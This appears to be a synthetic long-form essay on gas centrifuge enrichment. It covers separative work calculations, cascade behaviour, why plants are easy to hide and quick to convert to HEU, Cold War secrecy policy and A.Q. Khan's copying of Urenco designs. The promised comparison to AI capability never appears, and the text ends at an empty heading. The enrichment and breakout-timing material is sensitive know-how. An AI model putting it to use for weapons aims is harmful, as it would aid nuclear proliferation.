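# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of gas centrifuge technology, with a comparison to the spread of AI capability

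## How a gas centrifuge works and why a drawing is not enough

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube that separates the lighter isotope of uranium from the heavier one in a gas. Centrifuge plants make the fuel for most nuclear power stations, and the same machines can make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, copied centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, and took them to Pakistan. He and his suppliers later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

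A gas centrifuge is easy to describe but hard to build. That difficulty explains a good part of the time this closely held technology took to spread after its designs leaked.

### Two isotopes and a gas

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope, which sustains the chain reaction in a reactor. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%. Uranium below 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear plants, chose the 20% line because uranium above it is sensitive in the same way as plutonium, the other material used in bombs.

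Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, points out that uranium-235 decays much faster than uranium-238, so it made up a much larger share of uranium on the young Earth, perhaps 30%. About 1.7 billion years ago, the uranium in a rich seam in what is now Gabon was still more than 3% uranium-235, and the seam ran as a natural reactor. The share in natural uranium has since fallen too low for this to happen, which is why the enrichment industry exists.

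Ordinary chemistry does not help separate the two isotopes, because chemical behaviour depends on an atom's electrons, which are the same in both. The useful difference is their mass, which differs by 1.27% according to *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page from the World Nuclear Association. To use this difference, plant operators first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which has six fluorine atoms for each uranium atom. UF6 is solid at room temperature but turns directly into a gas at low pressure. Fluorine also has only one stable isotope, according to a World Nuclear University lecture (2025), so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. The fluorine adds the same mass to each molecule, which reduces the difference to a little under 1%.

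Inside the centrifuge the gas spins with the rotor, and the wall presses on it with something like a million times the force of gravity. Centrifugal force piles the gas up against the wall. The molecules then diffuse back against the pressure, and the lighter ones, which move slightly faster at any given temperature, get a little further back towards the centre. This leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Krass points out that centrifugal force does not separate the molecules directly, because it moves heavy and light ones outwards at the same rate, just as heavy and light passengers slide across the seat at the same rate when a car takes a sharp corner.

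That sideways difference is small, so engineers multiply it by making the gas circulate lengthwise too. Gas near the axis flows one way along the tube, gas near the wall flows the other way, and the two currents exchange molecules as they pass. As a result, the lighter isotope collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom, and the difference from end to end is usually much larger than the difference from axis to wall (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). Two streams leave the machine, an enriched "product" and a depleted "waste", which the industry also calls "tails".

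The separation factor, α, expresses how well one machine does this:

α = [x_P / (1 − x_P)] / [x_W / (1 − x_W)]

Here x_P is the fraction of uranium-235 in the product and x_W the fraction in the waste, so each bracket is the ratio of light atoms to heavy ones. Wood and colleagues give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Natural uranium has about 7.2 light atoms for every 1,000 heavy ones. A machine with a factor of 1.3 would split it into a product with roughly 8.2 and a waste with roughly 6.3. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% has about 42 light atoms for every 1,000 heavy ones.

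A single centrifuge falls far short of the enrichment needed and handles very little gas, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. Each stage enriches the output of the one before and sends its depleted gas back to the previous stage. Adding stages raises the enrichment, while adding machines in parallel within a stage increases the flow. The World Nuclear Association says a centrifuge cascade for reactor fuel has perhaps 10 to 20 stages. Gaseous diffusion, the older process, pushes UF6 through porous barriers and has a separation factor of no more than 1.004, so it needed about 1,400 stages to produce the same fuel.

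### How much work a kilogram takes

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Two balances come first, and MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, sets them out. Let F, P and W be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and x_F, x_P and x_W the fraction of uranium-235 in each. All the uranium that goes in must come out, and so must all the uranium-235:

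F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Solving for the feed gives F = P (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W).

These equations give the quantities of uranium and leave out the effort. The physicist Paul Dirac supplied a measure of that in 1941. As Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, a fair measure of a machine should not depend on what mixture someone happens to feed into it. Dirac assigned every mixture a value, equal to its mass times a function V of its composition, and counted the work of separation as the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

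V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

In these formulas, x is the fraction of uranium-235 in a batch, ln is the natural logarithm, and ΔU is the separative work in SWU when the masses are in kilograms. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. The SWU is a unit of mass, not energy, although for a given type of plant both the electricity bill and the capital cost rise in proportion to the separative work.

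Take 1 kg of reactor fuel at 4%, made from natural uranium at 0.711%, with 0.3% left in the waste.

1. Feed: F = (0.04 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 9.002 kg.
2. Waste: W = 9.002 − 1 = 8.002 kg.
3. Values: V(0.04) = 2.924, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869.
4. Work: ΔU = (1 × 2.924) + (8.002 × 5.771) − (9.002 × 4.869) = 2.92 + 46.18 − 43.83, or about 5.3 SWU.

A kilogram of the product has a lower V than a kilogram of natural uranium, even though the purpose of the process is to make the product. This is because V increases as uranium gets closer to being pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Eight of the nine kilograms have moved closer to pure uranium-238, and the gain in value comes from them.

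The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the waste. According to the World Nuclear Association, a kilogram of fuel enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium if the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg if it contains 0.20%. An operator with plenty of uranium and few machines can reduce the separative work by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste.

Some of the earliest European centrifuges managed about 1 SWU a year or less. At 1 SWU a year, five to six of them would have to run for a full year to make that single kilogram of fuel. A large power reactor, of 1,000 megawatts, needs about 140,000 SWU a year, so supplying it would take about 140,000 such machines. Anyone who wants enriched uranium in quantity must build either a great many centrifuges or better ones.

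### Speed, strength and the two Pakistani machines

Centrifuges improve mainly by spinning faster. Dirac also worked out the maximum output of a single centrifuge, which rises in proportion to the rotor's length and with the fourth power of the speed of its wall, so doubling the speed raises the maximum sixteenfold. Real machines fall short of this. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (2008), a modelling paper in the journal *Science & Global Security*, explains that in a very fast rotor the gas crowds so tightly against the wall that the middle of the tube is almost empty, and designers can no longer draw product from the region where the separation is best. Output then grows with roughly the square of the speed, so doubling the speed still gives about four times the output.

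A rotor that spins too fast tears itself apart. The tension in its wall grows with the density of the material and with the square of the wall's speed, so the maximum speed depends on the material's strength divided by its density. By the practical rule for output, a material that is twice as strong for its weight permits roughly twice the output from a rotor of the same length. The history of the centrifuge is therefore largely a history of materials. European designers began with aluminium, moved to very strong steels and ended with carbon fibre. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes outputs rising over that period from 1 SWU a year or less to nearly 100.

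Pakistan's first two types, the P-1 and the P-2, come early in this sequence, as both derive from early Urenco designs. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, and the 2008 modelling paper traces it to Dutch machines. The P-2 is a slightly modified German design with a rotor of high-strength steel, which lets it spin faster, but it is harder to make. By the paper's figures, the P-1 produces 2 to 2.5 SWU a year and the P-2 produces 5 to 6.

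| Machine | Output, SWU a year | Machines needed to fuel one large reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Early European centrifuge | about 1 | 140,000 |
| P-1 | 2–2.5 | 56,000–70,000 |
| P-2 | 5–6 | 23,000–28,000 |
| Modern European centrifuge | 40–100 | 1,400–3,500 |

These are outsiders' estimates of what a machine can do when it runs well. Governments have classified centrifuge research since 1960, and for a while analysts disagreed about what kind of machine the P-1 was. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2004 that the IAEA and people close to Urenco thought it was a simple German machine, while other analysts thought it was a more elaborate one with several segments. An Iranian official publicly described Iran's copy in 2006, and his account fits the Dutch design.

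### From drawings to a running plant

Suppose a government has a complete set of drawings, so its engineers know the shape of every part and how the parts fit together. What do they still have to learn?

Centrifuge builders first need a metal of uniform strength, because the rotor will fail at its weakest point. They then have to form the metal into a tube without losing that uniform strength. A workshop can follow the drawing exactly and still produce a rotor that bursts.

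The rotor must then be machined and balanced. By Krass's account, the wall of a modern rotor moves at more than twice the speed of sound in air, and at such speeds a slight unevenness in the wall makes the rotor shake violently. Long rotors are more difficult because a rotor, like a guitar string, has natural frequencies at which it bends, and a long one must pass through at least one of these before it reaches working speed. Engineers call such a machine supercritical. It has to pass through the resonance quickly and with enough damping to survive, both when it speeds up and when it slows down. Wood and colleagues mention that centrifuges tend to fail during these two phases.

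The bearings have to carry the rotor at full speed for years with hardly any friction. The American wartime effort is the best evidence of how much this matters. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia had separated isotopes by centrifuge in 1934, and during the Second World War his group worked on uranium for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. They understood the physics and had a good laboratory, and money was hardly a constraint. But according to Wood and colleagues, the centrifuge was not ready for use during the war because nobody had perfected a mechanically reliable bearing for such speeds. A team of captured German and Austrian specialists in the Soviet Union solved the problem after the war.

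The gas is also hard to handle. UF6 reacts with moisture to form hydrofluoric acid, which is very corrosive. Operators therefore keep the gas below atmospheric pressure nearly everywhere in the plant, so that a leak draws air in rather than letting UF6 out. This protects the staff, but it also means that a badly sealed plant draws damp air into its machines. The pressure inside the rotor must also stay low enough for the UF6 to remain a gas. If it condenses on the wall, it throws the rotor off balance and the machine crashes.

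Last, the engineers have to run many machines together, which takes different skills from getting one to spin. In the 2008 paper's simulation of a P-1, a cut in the feed changes the enrichment of the machine's product, and the machine takes about an hour to settle again. In a cascade, that product feeds other machines, so a disturbance in one stage spreads to neighbouring stages. Machines also break while the rest are running. The World Nuclear Association says that commercial centrifuges are meant to run for about 25 years without a stop and that operators cannot simply slow them down or restart them to suit demand. A new operator has to stop and start the machines repeatedly to find faults, and centrifuges are least suited to running that way.

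Much of what a team needs to get through these stages is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and documents do not fully convey. Examples include recognizing the sound of a failing bearing and knowing how long to wait before letting gas into a new machine. Krass surveyed all the known ways of enriching uranium and observed that the physical principles are mostly simple and long understood, but that turning a principle into an industrial process is usually slow and hard. Libya told the IAEA in 2004 that it had failed to produce a working centrifuge even with a European expert's help.

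However, Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could deny them. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. If he is right, the drawings matter less than Khan's customers supposed, because a competent national team could have done without them. Peter Jenkins, discussing the article, notes that American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict the technology or to work on the reasons governments have for wanting a weapon.

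Kemp's claim is about whether a state can build a centrifuge, while the list of hurdles is about how long it takes and how much goes wrong. They can both be true if almost any determined government could eventually build one but almost none could do it quickly. The two positions do disagree about how much time leaked designs save. If most of the time goes into finding out why rotors crash, a recipient of drawings skips the design work but still has to do most of the troubleshooting, so stolen designs should save fewer years than one would guess. They should save a lot if most of the time goes into design. Nuclear Engineering International reports that centrifuges are easier to operate than the alternatives once a team has mastered the first difficulties, and that a machine needs very little maintenance once it is installed, balanced and running, so most of the delay should come at the beginning.

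### Why a plant is easy to hide and quick to convert

Gaseous diffusion was unsuited to a secret programme because the plants were huge and used so much electricity. The first American plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was a U-shaped building nearly half a mile long. The World Nuclear Association cites an estimate that enrichment used 7% of all American electricity at the height of the Cold War. A diffusion plant used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), against about 50 for a modern centrifuge plant. Supplying the 140,000 SWU that a large reactor needs each year would therefore take about 40 megawatts of continuous power with diffusion and 0.8 megawatts with centrifuges.

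The difference is just as large per unit of floor area. Wood and colleagues put the power use of a diffusion plant at 10,000 watts per square metre and that of a typical centrifuge plant at about 160, which is comparable to a building where people prepare food. An infrared camera cannot pick out such a building, and its architecture is not distinctive either, because centrifuges fit into an ordinary industrial hall. The pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes, and Wood and colleagues judge that nobody could detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors can therefore use the traces to confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but not to search a whole country.

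A plant in full view raises a different worry, because most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach reactor grade, at 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 uranium-238 atoms, which leaves seven uranium-235 atoms in a total of 175. To go from there to weapons grade, at 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. (This count ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste.) According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material, so the later stages have little left to process. Wood and colleagues estimate that a state starting from enriched UF6 can make weapons material about three times faster than one starting from natural uranium.

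A centrifuge plant can also switch quickly from making reactor fuel to making HEU. Any cascade must run for some time before its product reaches the intended enrichment. Krass calls this the equilibrium time, and it depends on how much gas the plant holds and how many stages the gas must pass through. A diffusion plant holds a lot of gas and has over a thousand stages, so the wait can run to weeks or months, and Krass dismissed feeding its product back through the same plant for further enrichment as impractical. A centrifuge holds a few grams of gas, which operators can flush out in under an hour, and even early machines need only a few tens of stages to reach weapons grade. Wood and colleagues conclude that a cascade designed for reactor fuel could begin enriching its own product to HEU within days.

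International inspections are meant to catch a diversion early enough for other governments to respond, but days give them little time. A centrifuge plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could, by the same estimate, make HEU for dozens of weapons a year. Any country that has or plans a reactor has a respectable reason to want such a plant. Buying enrichment abroad is often cheaper, but Wood and colleagues calculate that enriching at home, even at triple the market price, adds less than 10% to the cost of nuclear electricity. A government can defend that expense as insurance against losing its fuel supply.

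## Secrecy and the first forecasts of spread, 1954–1975

The United States had an early lead in centrifuges and gave it up. Jesse Beams had used a centrifuge to separate the isotopes of chlorine in the mid-1930s, and when the American government began looking for a way to enrich uranium, it favoured his centrifuge. In 1941, centrifuge work received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe’s Centrifuges*).

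According to *Centrifuges*, an official history from the Department of Energy, Beams's experimental model achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, and planners feared that a small plant might need 25,000 machines instead of 6,000. Westinghouse engineers testing a full-scale version could not make a gas-tight, corrosion-proof seal, and motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. In November 1942 the leaders of the Manhattan Project chose other methods for the full-scale plants. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, decided that extending the centrifuge work was not justified.

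### A machine in one man's memory

A group of prisoners found the solution. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, was in a Soviet detention camp in 1946 when a German scientist already working for the Soviet nuclear programme had him moved to an institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. There he ran the rotor experiments for Max Steenbeck, a German physicist. Some of the staff doubted the work. One prisoner told the CIA after his return that a colleague did not expect industry ever to use centrifuges.

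By the early 1950s the group had a machine that ran reliably. Its rotor stood on the tip of a needle, so there was almost no friction, and an electromagnetic field turned it, as in an electric motor. Loose bearings let the rotor settle around its own centre of mass, whereas Beams's designs had tried to hold it in place. In a review of Kemp's history, Wellerstein stresses that there was no secret ingredient or special material. Engineers had known nearly all of these tricks since about 1900. According to Kemp, Beams's group could have built a working centrifuge during the war but never developed its design far enough. Wellerstein adds that the Manhattan Project gave each enrichment method to a single laboratory, often under one eminent scientist, so nobody else was in a position to find what Beams had missed.

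Kemp takes this as a sign that nearly any state can build the machine. It also shows that a well-funded team can spend years close to a simple solution without finding it, which makes someone who already knows it very valuable.

Zippe was such a person, and the Soviet authorities kept his notes when they released him in 1956. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he realised at a conference in 1957 how far ahead the Soviet group had been. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear work, brought him to Washington that year to describe what he had done, and then recruited him to repeat it. He rebuilt the centrifuge from memory between 1958 and 1960 at the University of Virginia, Beams's university. The project was unclassified, and its published progress reports included diagrams and photographs. Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future*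 credits Zippe's work with the basic design of Russian, American and European centrifuges.

### Countries X, Y and Z

American officials already called the possible spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth power" problem, N being the unknown number of countries that might eventually have a bomb. In letters of 15 and 19 February 1960, the AEC asked Union Carbide, the company that ran its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, how long various countries would need to make weapons material with centrifuges. Union Carbide had its answer ready on 26 February. In the covering letter, the company said it had no special qualifications for translating American requirements into foreign ones and regretted that it had not had time for a thorough study.

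Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960), in *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, sorted countries into three classes. Class X countries, such as West Germany and Sweden, had advanced industry and plenty of scientists. Class Y countries, such as Brazil and Israel, had competent scientists but limited industry. Class Z countries, such as Egypt and Cuba, had little of either. They forecast that a first weapon would take about 5 years for class X, 6.5 for class Y and 8 for class Z, compared with 4 for the United States. The plant they costed would make the uranium and shape it into metal parts but produce no other bomb components, so the figures are best read as the time to weapons material.

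To get these numbers, they measured industrial competence by steel and electricity consumption. They expressed each country's consumption of both, in total and per head, as a fraction of the American figure, and combined the fractions into one index. They compared the index with the industrial records of countries for which they had data, and derived factors for converting American times and costs into foreign ones. American builders would need three years for the plant. The converted times were 3.9 years for class X, 5.4 for class Y and 7.2 for class Z, with a first weapon about a year later in every case. The forecasts for Sweden and Egypt therefore differ only in construction time.

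The forecast also assumes, generously, that a government with no centrifuge would buy a prototype, which a class X or Y country could then copy with very little development work. A class Z country would buy finished centrifuges and nearly all the other equipment, and hire foreign advisers. The forecast therefore counts time from the point when a country already has access to a working centrifuge. The country would still have to build the plant and learn to run many centrifuges as a cascade, and Levin and colleagues had seen no sign that anyone had yet connected even two.

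They estimated the cost of two versions of the plant. With an existing German machine, a class Z country would pay about $62 million to build the plant and $7 million a year to run it, which they thought only a highly motivated government would accept. With an improved version of Zippe's machine, which they expected to take three years to develop, the plant would cost about $12 million to build and $2.5 million a year to run, but construction would take just as long.

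### Fifteen people and fifteen months

The AEC's staff could not judge the Nth power problem without knowing whether a group of centrifuges would work together, so the AEC paid for an experiment, which Union Carbide began later in 1960. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, reports the result, citing Kemp's history. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had mastered the centrifuge, learned to make every component in-house, and designed and run a cascade at 80% efficiency.

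A new country could not count on doing it in fifteen months. The team had Zippe's design and American industry behind it, worked for a company that already handled UF6 in bulk at its diffusion plant, and built only a test cascade, which is much less than a production plant. But the experiment removed the largest technical doubt in the February forecast. A small group that knew which machine to build could get a cascade running in little more than a year, so most of the five to eight years had to come from construction, weaker industry, or not knowing which machine to build.

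In March 1964 Union Carbide replaced the report with a longer study, *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), which raised the main time estimates to about 8 years for class X and 9 for both Y and Z. The American government withheld these estimates when it released the study, but they survive in a summary that the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent to the White House in 1965.

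| Class | Examples, 1960 and 1964 | Outside help | 1960 forecast | 1964, with knowledge of American work | 1964, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | None | 5 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| Y | Brazil, Israel, India | Some hardware and equipment | 6.5 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| Z | Egypt, Cuba, Peru, Pakistan | Advisers, centrifuges and most equipment | 8 years | 9 years | Not possible |

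The rise is mostly due to a change in the question. In 1960 the forecasters assumed that every country had a working centrifuge to copy. In 1964 they gave separate figures for countries with and without detailed knowledge of a good design. The figures for countries with that knowledge were close to the 1960 ones, with no change for class X, an increase of half a year for class Y and an increase of a year for class Z.

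The difference between the two 1964 columns is an early official estimate of how much a leaked design would help. It would cut the time needed from eight years to five for a class X country, and from nine to seven for a class Y country. A class Z country would need nine years with the design, provided that it could also hire advisers and import the equipment, and would never succeed without it. These were engineers' judgments that nobody had checked against a real case. Still, they imply that even with the design a country would need at least five years, and that a less industrial country would save less time.

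Levin and colleagues were not sure that a country starting from scratch would choose the centrifuge. A plutonium-producing reactor was a safer choice for a class Y country in 1964, because anyone could read about reactors in the open literature. They expected that to change as centrifuges improved and details got out, so they urged the United States and its allies to keep the technology secret and to control exports of advanced machines and critical parts. They thought publishing the previous three years of work would let more countries take the centrifuge route and shorten the time needed.

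### Brazil's three centrifuges

American officials had tried to stop one sale before any of these studies existed. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on them for the wartime German nuclear project. Brazil also asked openly to buy three small machines from a German firm. Burr (2015), who assembled the American records, found that the State Department thought the sale "contrary to U.S. interests" but found no document explaining why. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and occupation law tightly limited enrichment work. In November 1954 the Allied board that enforced the law refused to permit the sale. The American government had pressed for the refusal and did not want the Brazilians to know.

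The occupation ended the next year, and within a few years the Brazilians had their centrifuges. The refusal had delayed the export for as long as the Allies had legal power over German exports.

What Brazil gained is less clear. In August 1960 Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, assured a closed hearing of Congress that the Brazilians did not know how to make centrifuges. When Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether he meant that Brazil could not reproduce something it had bought, Marshall said yes, because the machines were hard to produce and the Brazilians lacked the knowledge. Yet six months earlier Levin and colleagues had named Brazil as a typical class Y country, and had assumed that such a country could copy a purchased prototype with little effort. Marshall and the forecasters disagreed about how much of the skill of making centrifuges can be learned from the machine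 itself and how much only from the people who make it. If Marshall was right, the forecast of 6.5 years was too short for Brazil. British officials, however, had the impression that the Brazilians had already connected their three machines into a cascade.

### A secret "worth trying" to keep

By 1960 the best centrifuge work in the West was German, and none of it was secret. AEC officials told the State Department, the CIA and the White House that about 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant. The AEC classified American research that year, but this was counterproductive at first. As Wellerstein points out, Americans now needed a security clearance to work on the centrifuge, while Europeans carried on freely and Zippe went back to Europe.

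So the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the AEC's chairman, John McCone, set out to persuade West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify their work as well. They said they wanted to prevent the spread of weapons, and the records suggest that they meant it. The United States also had a commercial interest, because it supplied the West's enriched uranium. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes how Soviet progress and European enthusiasm together threatened American control of that market. One State Department official warned that some German industrialists might well suspect that secrecy was a way to protect the American monopoly, and tell both governments "to go to hell".

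That official, Arthur Hartman, foresaw "terrible problems" with the idea. If the West German government classified nuclear research, its neighbours would wonder whether it was building a bomb, which it had promised by treaty not to do. Karl Carstens, a senior official in the German foreign ministry, shared this fear and suggested that scientists might restrain themselves voluntarily. Herter thought this suggestion was weak. The German government also could not legally classify its centrifuge work while the British or the Dutch left theirs open, so all three governments had to act together.

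An American team visited the three governments in July 1960 and found them more willing to accept secrecy than it had expected. But Burr found ample records of doubts among technical experts. British experts pointed out that enough was already in print for someone to build an inefficient cascade and make HEU with it. Groth told the AEC that secrecy came a "bit late". Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, agreed that the Germans had published widely, even on cascades. But he noted that they had not released their practical know-how, and thought this might be the part worth protecting. His argument is the strongest case for secrecy in the record. It depends on the view Marshall took of the Brazilians, that people cannot easily learn to make the machine from documents or even from a finished example.

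McCone told Congress that an advanced industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the centrifuge if it chose, and that getting the secret under control might be almost impossible, but he thought it "worth trying". Privately he had told Herter that controls would work only for a while, and he wondered whether the United States might do better to flood the market with cheap reactor fuel so that fewer countries would bother to enrich their own, a policy that would not have deterred a government that wanted a bomb.

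The negotiations themselves leaked to a trade newsletter, which reported them in August 1960 and infuriated the Germans. On 11 October the story was on the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Because of an attempt to keep the centrifuge secret, newspaper readers learned that it might be a cheap way to make a bomb. Two days later the German government confirmed that it was classifying the work, and blamed the Americans. The Dutch classified their own work early in 1961.

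The result was an unwritten understanding, which officials later called the "gentlemen's agreement". It aimed to classify "any further developments", as Charles Sullivan of the State Department told Congress, and did not try to recover what was already published. The American government later sought a formal agreement, but the Germans strongly opposed it. In about January 1967, an AEC task force recommended keeping the arrangement, while conceding that a country with no access to the secrets might still make significant progress from open sources.

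In the United States, at least, secrecy meant that few people had access to centrifuge technology. Through 1966, only 600 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

### Three governments, one machine

West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain wanted the centrifuge for commercial reasons. They were building nuclear power stations and did not want to depend on the United States for fuel, and none of them was keen to pay for the development alone. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop and exploit the centrifuge together. In 1971 their industrial partners, British Nuclear Fuels, the Dutch company Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) and the German company Uranit, founded Urenco.

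The treaty made commercial sense, but it weakened the secrecy of the previous decade. Until then each country had guarded its own designs. Now the partners had to share German designs with Dutch engineers, and staff in more than one country and company could see them. The partners also gave engineering and production work to outside firms, whose employees needed technical information to do it. Each new firm had its own hiring and security practices, and a lapse at any of them could expose designs from all three countries.

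Haste made this worse. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that soon after the treaty UCN was "in a hurry" to set up a German centrifuge in the Netherlands, so a contractor's employee saw much of its design data. Secrets also leaked from the German side. In the 1980s at least two experts from MAN Technologie, a firm in partnership with Urenco, helped Iraq with centrifuge designs. When Urenco reviewed its security in the 1990s, it found no sign that its own staff had passed anything on, but it severely limited what consultants and contractors could see.

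That precaution came about twenty years late. FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory, was one of the outside firms working for UCN in the early 1970s, and Abdul Qadeer Khan was the employee who saw the German data there.

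## Pakistan copies the European designs, 1974–1987

Khan came from Bhopal in British India, moved to Pakistan in 1952, and left in 1961 to study in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. He finished a doctorate in metallurgical engineering in 1972 and started at FDO that May. His own work there was on strengthening the metal parts of centrifuges, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), a timeline from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

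Within a week he had visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance, though his employers agreed to that visit and to many later ones. Late in 1974 UCN gave him the designs of two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, to translate into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to the designs for 16 days.

On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help Pakistan. He had been at FDO for over two years by then, and nothing in Laufer's chronology suggests that Pakistan had sent him there.

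Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975. Laufer reports that Khan took copied blueprints of centrifuges and other components, along with contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

Analysts disagreed for years about which machines the blueprints showed. Laufer traces the P-1 to the German G-1, as did the IAEA in a February 2004 report on Libya. But a senior official who had worked on the Iranian and Libyan investigations told the newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* that this was a mistake and that the "finger prints" were Dutch. Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a statement from a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, repeats the official's claim and adds that parts of the P-1 resemble the 4-M, an advanced Dutch centrifuge then under development.

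The Iranian official's 2006 description also points to a Dutch machine. So Khan probably got the P-2 design during his 16 days with the German papers, while the P-1, which Pakistan built first, came from designs he could reach through his ordinary work.

### The photographer's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, later told a government working group that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memorandum on how the state had treated Veerman, establishes that he then telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. He called again after seeing no sign of any action. The ministry's lawyers could not determine whether he gave Khan's name.

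In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew that the supervisor got along well with Khan. He gave a detailed account that September, nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting with the parent company's management and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service.

Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors of Khan's curious interest in centrifuges while Khan was still at FDO. The working group and later the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority dated his report to September 1976, after Khan had left. Veerman's memory was not always reliable; he recalled about 30 interviews with the security service and the police, while the security service's file records three with its own officers. The ministry could confirm only two warnings from before Khan's departure, both anonymous calls to a secretary.

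In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking him to photograph items that were state secrets, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's directors. In October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 1979 he told the security service that a director had repeatedly asked for the letter and had thought it better to burn it, because it could be dangerous for FDO if the police got it. Veerman refused to give it to the director and eventually gave the original letters to the security service.

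In 2020 the Whistleblowers Authority found it plausible that FDO had dismissed Veerman because of his reports. In *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, a 2022 letter to parliament, the Dutch interior minister regretted that Veerman, who had died the year before, had waited so long for recognition. She found no evidence that the state had harmed him, but conceded that much could no longer be investigated after more than 40 years.

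### Why nobody stopped him

According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence also suspected Khan and began watching him soon after he started at FDO, because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his projects. In a book excerpt published by Simon & Schuster, David Albright, an American specialist on nuclear smuggling, dates the growing suspicion to the autumn of 1975. That October, Khan reportedly asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland, and FDO moved him away from enrichment work.

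The transfer was the only firm step anyone took while Khan was still in the country. It limited what he could see afterward but did not affect what he had already copied, and he may have taken it as a sign that he had little time remaining. He left two months later.

Carelessness is the simpler explanation for how Khan got away in 1975, though some people suspect that the Dutch let him go on purpose. His employers had waived the clearance rule themselves, and asking too many questions was hardly grounds for an arrest. Stop Wapenhandel recounts a December 2004 *New York Times* report that the CIA twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s, so that it could go on watching Pakistan's programme. If those dates are right, American pressure explains why Khan could later visit the Netherlands safely, but not how he got away in 1975.

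In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had known about Khan's activities for four years before telling the British government, their partner in Urenco. She replied that a working group had examined how far the Dutch administration had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

### A censored report and a lost conviction

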